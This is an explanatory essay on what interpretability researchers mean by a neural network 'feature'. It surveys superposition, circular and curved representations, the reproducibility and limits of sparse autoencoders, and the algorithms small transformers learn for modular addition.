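Two dimensions are an extreme case, because the number of directions that fit with only a small overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. People often combine the claim that the activation is a sum of directions with the claim that a weighted sum can read each property back. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the two. Reading with weighted sums achieves less than nonlinear methods could. But even when both claims hold, a layer can store exponentially many properties relative to its number of neurons, so a lack of space is not an objection to the strong hypothesis.

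Because the experimenters choose the toy model's properties, these results don't show which properties a language model stores, or that its activations come from a list of separate properties.

Even in the toy model, the network may not keep the properties it receives. Elhage and colleagues also made pairs of properties that always occur together, as fur and ears might in pictures of animals. When the network had too little room to store both properties, it stored only their sum, $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, and ignored the difference. The network then had one direction for what the experimenters had listed as two features. The mixture looked like a mistake in the case of "cat + car", but here it is the most useful thing for the network to represent.

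### Circles for weekdays and months

Some properties seem to need more than one direction. For example, each day of the week is as close to the day before it as to the day after it, and seven points on a straight line can't be arranged this way. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) define a feature as a function that assigns a list of $d$ numbers to some of the inputs in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They then ask when such a feature is truly multi-dimensional rather than a combination of simpler ones.

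On their definition, a feature is *reducible* if one can rotate and shift it so that it splits into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent,

$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

as might be roughly true of the latitude and longitude of places. Or the feature may be a mixture, in which the inputs fall into two separate groups and $b$ is always 0 in one of them. A feature for dog breeds could be like this if each breed had its own direction. A feature that can't be split in either way is *irreducible*.

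If seven weekdays lie evenly on a circle, with Monday at $(1, 0)$ and Tuesday at $(0.62, 0.78)$, the two coordinates are not independent, because a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0. No rotation removes this kind of dependence. The condition about mixtures is harder to apply. One can draw a line through any two of the seven points and let $b$ be the distance from that line, so even a perfect weekday circle is strictly a mixture under the definition. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility by calculating the least information the two parts share under any rotation, and how many of the points fit into a narrow band.

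Researchers searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2, they found planes in which weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century lie in order around a circle. The three groups ranked between 9th and 28th out of 1,000 for irreducibility.

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday or what month is four months from January.

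| Model | Weekday questions answered correctly | Month questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a neat shape in activation space doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it. In the other two models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the word "Monday" to a circle, then replaced Monday's point with the point for another day. They also set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that the model couldn't recover the original day from elsewhere. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a question about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to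 the final word of the question.

They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, where no weekday normally lies, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. In another test, phrases for very early on a weekday shifted the activation towards the previous day, and phrases for very late shifted it towards the next. This suggests that the circle represents time continuously, even though the names of the days are separate words.

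The interventions provide stronger evidence than the definition alone could. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is purely statistical and doesn't refer to any effect on the output. Whether a feature counts as reducible also depends on the texts. If the texts mentioned only Mondays and Thursdays, the same plane would contain just two points on a line, and the feature would be reducible even though no weight in the model had changed. When a feature does split into independent parts, the definition may not determine which ones. A two-dimensional bell curve, such as the one for the dog's size and the brightness of the light, splits equally well along any pair of perpendicular axes.

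### Adding and scaling

An earlier version of this work started a debate about whether the circles refute the linear representation hypothesis. Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition in the toy models paper, which he co-wrote, had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim much more important and would use "linear representation" only for that.

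His version has two conditions. The network must represent several features at once by adding their vectors, and it must represent a more intense feature with a longer vector. Neither condition requires a feature to be one-dimensional. A weekday circle can satisfy both if the angle represents the day and the distance from the centre represents how strongly the idea of a weekday is present. As the intensity falls, the circle shrinks to a point. This fits what Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2, where the points form something like a cone, with an additional dimension for intensity.

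Olah's conditions also explain why probes and steering vectors work on such features. The possible activations for any one day lie on a ray from the centre, and that ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so a researcher who only cares about Tuesday will find a direction for Tuesday. But a circle has infinitely many rays and none is special, so counting each as a feature would give infinitely many features. Olah suggests that continuity is a reason to count the circle as one feature instead, for example if midnight at the end of Tuesday is represented between Tuesday and Wednesday. In the published version of their paper, Engels and colleagues accept the distinction and now describe their circles as linear, because each lies in a small flat subspace, but not one-dimensionally linear.

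With this change, the hypothesis is consistent with the circles. It would still fail if networks combined features in some way other than addition, and addition may not be enough. Wattenberg and Viégas ask whether networks have more structure than a "bag of features", since most computer programs use data structures much more complex than a set. If a picture shows a red cube and a blue ball, adding the vectors for red, cube, blue and ball gives the same sum as for a blue cube and a red ball. A network that can tell the two pictures apart must also represent something else, such as which colour belongs to which shape. It might use more directions for this, but then "red" is no longer the only direction that carries information about redness.

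### Why the curves bend

The shapes are often more complicated than circles. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, re-examined the weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and found that the apparent circles also weave up and down in a third dimension, which the two-dimensional plots did not show. They found similar bent loops for colours and dates in one of OpenAI's text embedding models, with the colours in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a winding curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation of over 0.99 between the year and its position along the curve.

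Modell and colleagues define a feature as a *metric space*, a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. A property that is only present or absent has one value. Years form an interval, and the distance between two of them is the number of years between them. Hues and dates of the year form circles. They then suppose that a continuous, reversible map takes each value to a direction in activation space. The representation therefore has the same overall form as the feature, so an interval becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop, though both may be bent.

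They suggest that bending lets the next layer read more from the same feature. Suppose a layer stores three periods, early, middle and late, as the points −1, 0 and 1 on a straight line. A weighted sum can detect "late" or "early", but it can't be high for "middle" and low for both others, because it can only rise or fall steadily along a line. If the layer instead stores each period $z$ as the pair $(z, z^2)$, the points become $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The next layer can then use a weighted sum plus a constant to compute $1 - z^2$, which is 1 for the middle period and 0 for the others.

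A second hypothesis connects distances. Suppose that the cosine between two nearby representations depends only on the distance $d$ between their values, as $g(d^2)$. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, which for small $d$ is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. Every small step in the feature therefore has a proportional step in activation space, and the length of a whole path satisfies

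$$L(\text{path in activation space}) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L(\text{path in the feature}).$$

If neighbouring years had a cosine of 0.995, for example, each step would be 0.1 long and the path from 1900 to 1999 would be 9.9 long. But all the points lie on a sphere of radius 1, whose largest circles are 6.3 around, so the curve must bend through further dimensions to avoid crossing itself. On this account, the useful distance between two years is the distance along the curve, and the straight-line distance between their activations is a poor guide to how far apart they are.

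These curves share activation space with everything else the network represents. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes a probe for separating them. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the release year of a song. Modell's probe searches for the functions of the year that weighted sums of the activations can predict best, then uses them to reconstruct the curve. He applied it to Llama 2's activations for the names of 29,503 songs, films and books. Weighted sums could roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. For the names of US places, they could roughly separate many of the states. They predicted some of the functions the probe found more accurately than they predicted the release year or the place's coordinates.

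The model also seems to use the curve for time. When Modell changed the activations by adding vectors that trace the curve, he could push the model towards naming a chosen release year. This is evidence that the vehicle is the whole curve, which a single direction for "later" would describe less well. It is less clear that the decades are the model's own units, because the probe's functions are determined only up to a rotation, and Modell chose a rotation that makes each of them close to zero for most years. He also had to choose time as the concept before fitting the probe, just as Park and colleagues had to choose their word pairs.

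### What a shape can represent

Geometry can describe the form of a vehicle quite precisely, such as whether a model stores weekdays on a line, on a circle or at seven unrelated points. Experiments can then check whether the model uses that form. But very different things can have the same form. The seven notes from A to G also repeat in a cycle, so if features are metric spaces, the notes and the weekdays are the same feature apart from the label. Similarly, the numbers from 1900 to 1999 have the same distances between them as the years, so a curve with 100 points in that order could represent either.

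More data about the shape would not show which of these contents it represents. The curve that Modell found is a harder case, because a title such as "Bohemian Rhapsody" doesn't contain a date, so the model must add information that isn't in its input. That information might be the release year, the period in which the artist was active, or the period that other texts associate with the work. These usually agree, and where they do, the activations would lie on much the same curve whichever one the model added.

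Whether a reading is an error also depends on what it is taken to represent, as it did for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. In the pentagon, the reading for property 2 is 0.62 when only properties 1 and 3 are present. This is an error only because the experimenters stipulated what each direction stands for.

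## Features as the units a sparse autoencoder finds

Nobody can stipulate what the directions in a language model stand for, and methods that start from word pairs or release years only work for concepts that a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a concept to start with, because it learns a dictionary of directions from a layer's activations alone. Many researchers call these directions features, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature is one of them. If we turn this usage into a definition, a feature is any direction that an SAE learns.

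Defining features as the units a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds would be a good definition if everyone who trained one got the same features and they were the right ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that it has no rival, nothing is missing and no unit splits into smaller ones. Some researchers had conjectured that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

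### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $f(x)$, which contains one strength for each unit in the dictionary. The *decoder* turns the strengths back into an estimate of the activation, $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ works like a probe, since it takes a weighted sum of the layer's neurons. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. It may be the ReLU from the toy model, or a function that keeps only the $k$ largest results (a TopK SAE) or those above a learned threshold (a JumpReLU SAE). The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that unit's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. So each unit has one set of weights for reading the activation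 and another for rebuilding it, and the two can point in different directions.

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large collection of text, record a layer's activations and adjust the SAE's weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more units become active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $S$ is often the sum of the strengths. In that case researchers fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty because they fix the number of active units.

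This loss has no term for what the text is about, so the units come without labels. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe how researchers usually label them. A language model called the explainer is given a few passages on which the unit is highly active and writes a short description, which becomes the unit's label. A second model, the judge, uses the label to predict how active the unit will be on other passages. The label gets a high score if these predictions are accurate.

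This test can miss a unit's second meaning. In Zhang and Wang's example, a unit fires at mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Suppose the explainer sees only passages about Socrates, and the judge checks 100 random tokens. There is a 99% chance that none of those tokens mentions either one, in which case the judge cannot detect that the label omits Los Angeles.

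### Three colours and three shapes

As with the red and blue cubes and eggs, a procedure that favours few active units may return combinations of properties even when it works as intended. Leask and colleagues give an example in which a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Suppose that the layer has a direction of length 1 for each of these six properties, all at right angles. The activation for a blue square is then

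$$x = c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}.$$

An SAE with six units can have one unit for each of the six directions, while an SAE with nine units can have one for each combination of color and shape, such as $(c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$ for blue squares.

| For a blue square | Six units | Nine units |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| Strengths | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
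| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every picture perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the nine units. It would also be lower if it counted active units, because each picture would activate one unit instead of two. The encoder can easily compute these units. For the blue-square unit, it can add the readings along blue and square, subtract 1 and replace negative results with 0, which gives 1 for a blue square and 0 for anything else. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the strength in the table.

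So if there is room for nine units, the loss favours a dictionary in which no unit represents blue, although by assumption the layer has a direction for blue. The sparsity penalty is based on a guess that a layer's real features are rarely active together. Here exactly one colour and one shape are active in every picture, so the penalty favours the wrong units.

The nine units also have a disadvantage that the loss doesn't measure. Suppose the pictures used to train the SAE included no blue squares. The six units could still represent a blue square, because blue and square each appeared in other pictures. The eight units for the other combinations could not, because every unit that contributes blue also contributes a circle or a triangle, and no unit can have a negative strength to cancel that shape.

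### Splitting and absorption

As real dictionaries grow, several narrow units often replace a broad one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues cite a unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three units replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. In the shapes example, "blue" splits into blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles. But "blue square" also comes from splitting "square", so it can equally be described as a combination of the old units "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues found units like this in GPT-2, with directions close to those of several units in a smaller SAE. Splitting has no natural stopping point until every activation in the training data has its own unit, and the dictionary would then only be a copy of the data.

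In *absorption*, a narrow unit fires in place of a broad unit on some inputs where both would be expected to fire. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a unit for words that start with the letter L and another for the token "lion". If the lion unit's direction already includes the L direction, the lion unit alone can represent both at "lion", and in the simplest case the penalty again falls from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$. The L unit then fires at "lamp" and "ladder" but not at "lion".

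Absorption makes errors hard to interpret. When the "starts with L" unit doesn't fire on "lion", the information is still in the activation, but the SAE has assigned it to another unit. Someone who relied on the label might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent that "lion" starts with L. When a unit fails to fire on an input that fits its label, the mistake could be in the model, in the label or in how the SAE divided the activation.

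### Training again from another seed

Like other networks, an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. If the units it finds belong to the language model, changing the seed should have little effect on which units it finds.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 units each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. The order of units in an SAE is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm to pair each unit in one SAE with a different unit in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

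Only 42% of the units passed. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the units in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Two much larger SAEs, each with 131,000 units and trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their units. Many of the unshared units had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The unit paired with it in the other SAE had a vague label about characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1.

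Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 SAEs of 16,384 units each, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. For each unit in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a unit whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that unit's. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. They found more agreement than Paulo and Belrose did, probably in part because their SAEs had fewer units and the encoder weights didn't have to match.

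The average hides a split, since many units reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never. The sizes of the two groups depend on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Average active units | Variance explained | Units found in at least 95% of runs | Units found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
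| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible type of SAE reconstructs the activations least accurately. More training doesn't make every unit reproducible. For the TopK SAEs, the share of units that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The units that disappear seem to matter less. They fire less than half as often as the stable ones, and 38.9% of their labels mention substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable units. To measure the units' effect on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues left some out of the reconstruction and passed the result to the later layers. Removing stable units damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

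Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest why some units are unstable. In an artificial test, they built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time. Units for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the same plane. One would expect this pattern if a model stores something like the weekday circle, because each SAE has to divide the circle into rays, and different SAEs can do this differently while still finding the same plane.

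It is less clear how far this explains the unstable units in GPT-2. They do lie in a smaller space than the stable ones, and that space is similar from seed to seed. But by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, it has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole layer, compared with about 80% for the stable units, so it is much larger than a plane. The researchers don't claim that every unstable unit arises this way.

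Even if SAEs trained from different seeds agreed, that would not show that they had found the directions the layer uses. In the example of the coloured shapes, SAEs with nine units could well find the same nine combinations from every seed, because those have the lower loss, but none of the combinations would match any of those directions.

### Smaller and larger dictionaries

To find out what larger SAEs add, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 units. They then added single units from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they call *stitching*, and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the new unit carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already had the information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Units whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every unit's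 direction in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error.

By this standard, small SAEs miss features that larger ones find, since 657 of the 1,536 units in one SAE were new compared with the SAE half its size. One of the new units responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest units in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this unit was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, twice as much as the larger one's.

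Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their units are often not atomic. Leask and colleagues showed this with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE instead of on activations. They took an SAE with 49,152 units and rebuilt each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-units, using about four for each. A unit for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check such breakdowns, they showed a language model the labels of a unit's meta-units and asked it to pick the unit from five candidates. It picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-units also resembled the units of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

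This is good evidence that units in large SAEs combine properties that smaller SAEs represent separately, but weaker evidence that the meta-units are the most basic units. They explain only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A meta-SAE also depends on a sparsity setting and a dictionary size, so the same doubts apply to it. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found canonical units and are unsure whether any exist.

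### Units in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a unit with a clear label reflects something the model has learned, by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They took language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. As a control, they used a trained model but gave each token a new random code every time it occurred, so that the activations contained no consistent information about the text.

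A language model then labelled 100 units from each SAE and tested the labels. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained network scored higher than the random one.

Heap and colleagues think the text itself may be the explanation. Most words and topics are rare, so text is already sparse, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. An SAE can then find a unit for a particular word, and the label "the word *lion*" will predict that unit's activity very well. However, in the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. In the random networks, units in later layers still responded to only one token or a few.

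Agreement between seeds separates trained networks from random ones better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, hardly any units were stable across seeds, though many labels still scored well. A high label score therefore shows that the label describes well when a unit fires, but not that training produced the unit, let alone that the model uses it.

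Average scores can also hide the units that matter most, because thousands of rare, easily labelled units can outweigh them if all units count equally. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten units that fire most often typically account for 7.8% of the total activity on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs, even in dictionaries with thousands of units. The units that contribute most activity tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest.

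### Atoms that can be told apart

It might be better to say first what a good dictionary must be like and then look for an SAE that finds one. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, define *atoms* as directions that overlap little and from which one can build every activation using at most $K$ at a time. They rely on a classical result about when there is only one way to do this. If $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two directions (the cosine, ignoring its sign), the combination is unique whenever

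$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K - 1}.$$

If only one direction is active at a time, the limit on overlap is 1, so any set of distinct directions works. With two active, the overlap must stay below 1/3, and with 50, below about 0.01. The pentagon in the toy model fails the test for two because some pairs of its directions have a cosine of −0.81. This fits the earlier finding that the network can't reliably read two properties at once.

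Hu and colleagues call a dictionary *stable* to the extent that it meets this condition, excluding the worst cases. This kind of stability is about whether one can tell apart the directions within a dictionary, and is unrelated to whether training with different random seeds produces similar dictionaries.

The overlap formula depends on the whole dictionary because ordinary angles can change when one rewrites a network without changing its outputs. This causes a problem when there are more directions than dimensions. In the pentagon, the formula multiplies every overlap by 0.4. The largest falls to 0.32, so the pentagon now passes the test for two active directions. Yet any two directions that aren't parallel can be combined to reach any point in the plane, so there are many ways to build each activation. The classical result assumes directions of length 1, so a high stability score doesn't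 guarantee a unique combination unless one rescales the directions to length 1 under the new formula.

Hu and colleagues compared the stability of five types of SAE in eight settings, which covered language models and image generators. The type they propose resembles a JumpReLU SAE, but its units can have negative as well as positive strengths. It scored above 98% in all eight settings, including 99.8% on Wikipedia text in Google's Gemma-2-2B, where a TopK SAE scored 39.3%.

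The researchers also rated by hand how consistent the units' meanings were. Across the 40 combinations of SAE type and setting, stability and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71. Hu and colleagues conclude that stable atoms are more *monosemantic*, or closer to having a single meaning. But each of the 40 points is an average over many units, so the result mainly shows that types of SAE that produce more distinguishable directions also tend to produce units with clearer meanings. Within one dictionary, the most distinguishable units might not have the clearest meanings.

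Even these atoms rarely match human concepts one to one. Hu and colleagues compared them with HowNet, a database in which experts define words using a set of basic concepts. Only about 1% of the basic concepts corresponded to a single atom, and most needed more than six, usually from several layers. Hu and colleagues infer that atoms are finer pieces from which models build human concepts. The SAEs may instead have split those concepts, as we would expect from the sparsity penalty.

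### What counts as one meaning

All of this assumes that we know what counts as one meaning. Suppose that one SAE has a unit for dogs and another has separate units for greyhounds, poodles and terriers. Each unit has a one-word label, and neither "dog" nor "greyhound" is obviously the natural unit. "Greyhound" seems simpler if we look at the animals it covers, since they vary less. But "dog" seems simpler if we count the conditions an animal has to meet, since a greyhound must meet all the conditions for being a dog and others too.

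*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that researchers use at least five criteria without distinguishing them. A unit might count as monosemantic because

- it fires on a coherent set of inputs,
- it reliably detects a particular concept,
- a short description captures its behaviour,
- it plays a single causal role in the model's computation, or
- it can't be split into smaller components.

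The criteria for a feature can conflict. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a unit that fires for every blue square and nothing else, and can be labelled in two words. If the network uses colour and shape separately, the unit has no causal role of its own, and separate units for blue and for square better describe what the network does.

The paper argues that some criteria are only inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity, while others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. It keeps two criteria in its definition: the unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

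The phrase "at the chosen level of detail" offers a way to deal with the greyhound example. Splitting "dog" into breeds probably adds nothing to an explanation of why a model answers "animal", but it may help explain why the model recommends a particular dog lead. Zhang and Wang also treat monosemanticity as relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. This is a sensible way to use the word, but it means we have to choose what to explain before we can list a model's monosemantic features.

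The requirement that a feature be a causal variable is less flexible, because it depends on the network. It is also the requirement that the SAE procedure does least to meet. The loss compares an activation with its reconstruction and doesn't involve any later layer. A direction that has no effect on the rest of the network can therefore get a unit if it helps to reconstruct the activations, and the usual labels would not show that it has no effect.

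### Useful without being the true units

Many researchers who use SAEs can accept most of these results, because the units can be useful even if they don't reflect how the network is organized. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the units as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. Engels and colleagues, for example, used SAE units to decide where to look for the weekday circles, and used other tests to find out what was there.

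This is a good defence of SAEs as a tool, but it abandons the definition of features as SAE units. An SAE can split a feature, absorb part of it or miss it only if features are something other than the units it returns. If a feature were by definition an SAE unit, the units for blue squares and for Supreme Court citations would be features as soon as one run produced them, and their absence from the next run could not be an error.

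This definition is best at specifying a vehicle, since each unit has exact weights. Any one dictionary also excludes nearly all directions. But the definition gives no basis for choosing one seed or dictionary size over another, and if units from every run count, the list grows with each new run. A unit's content comes from its label, which people or language models write based on passages of text. Those passages are rarely enough to determine whether the unit is about dogs or only about the words people use when writing about them.

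For exploration, finding a unit is more informative than failing to find one. If a sparse autoencoder has a unit that seems to respond to deception, researchers can change the unit's strength and see how the model behaves. If it has no such unit, the model may still represent deception, because an autoencoder trained with another random seed or a larger dictionary might have had one. This uncertainty is a serious problem for the plan to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous.

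## Features as the variables of the network's own computation

Many interpretability researchers say that features are the variables of the algorithm the network runs, as in Olah's comparison with a compiled program. Unlike an SAE unit, a variable by definition plays a part in the computation. But applying this definition requires knowing the algorithm. Nobody knows it for a whole language model, so the clearest examples come from small networks that do arithmetic.

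### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers. The numbers $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to 112, and the network has to give the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 113, much as hours on a clock start again after 12. Each number has its own input unit, so nothing in the input shows that 7 comes just before 8. Trained on 30% of the possible pairs, the network eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

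The network adds numbers by adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, the position of 3. A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, and two identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

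Here $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. On the clock, 7 has cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5, and 8 has cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87. The identities give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees.

The last step gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest. With 113 positions on the circle, however, the answers next to the right one score 0.998. The network avoids near-ties by using five circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, neighbouring numbers are $k$ positions apart, so $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, the scores are:

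| Candidate answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Too high by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Too high by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the first circle, the correct answer and one that is too high by 8 are almost indistinguishable, but on the second they are as far apart as possible.

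If this is the algorithm, the last step should need only ten readings from the middle layer, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions that account for nearly all of the weights leading from the layer's 512 neurons to the answers. The predicted cosines and sines explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the readings along these directions. The network's error fell by half when the researchers kept only these directions, and when they removed them instead, it did worse than a network that gives every answer the same probability.

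This is strong evidence about a network's variables, but hardly anyone would call these variables notable properties of numbers. For example, the cosine on the circle with frequency 42 is highest for the numbers 0, 35, 78, 43 and 70. Someone who tried to label it from these five numbers, as people label SAE units, would probably not guess what the network uses it for.

### Three accounts of the middle layer

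The identities contain products such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$, but a ReLU neuron doesn't multiply its inputs together. Nanda and colleagues went through every possible input and showed that the middle layer's output fits the products, but they did not explain how the layer multiplies.

One of the researchers later guessed that it uses the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

A group of ReLU neurons can approximate the squaring function with a series of straight segments, so the layer could compute two approximate squares and subtract one from the other.

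*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found a different mechanism in a related kind of network. These networks add numbers from 0 to 58 and always give both numbers equal attention, so they start by averaging the two points on each circle. On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 7 and 8 is at 225 degrees, slightly inside the circle. Doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, which is again the position of 3. Researchers call this the "pizza" algorithm and the earlier one the "clock" algorithm. The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because the point halfway between them is so close to the centre that its angle is hard to determine. The paper found that the networks compensate with extra circles of twice the frequency.

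To double the angle $\theta$ of the halfway point, the middle layer approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\theta + \phi)]\,\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2\theta - wc).$$

Since $2\theta = w(a+b)$, the right-hand side is the score for the candidate $c$, apart from a constant. Each neuron has its own value of $\phi$ and contributes the area of one narrow rectangle under the curve. The next layer adds up these areas. For this to work, a neuron's output weights have to contain $2\phi$, and Yip and colleagues found almost exactly that. Their results also held in another 150 networks.

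The network from 2023 may not compute an integral too, since it learned how much attention to give each number. But the example shows how hard it is to be sure of a network's variables even when it has one layer and a known task. In all three accounts, cosines and sines enter and leave the middle layer, but the accounts differ on what is inside it. The two squares would be variables of the network if the second account were right, but they don't exist in the third.

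The answer also depends on how abstract the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm at a higher level. In both, neurons that share a frequency respond to numbers at roughly regular intervals. In a pizza network for 59 numbers, one group responds to numbers about four apart. Each group narrows down the answer, and combining groups with different intervals leaves only one possibility. Similarly, the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. On this description, the two kinds of network have the same variables, though they still differ at the level of cosines and halfway points.

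### A counter in a loop

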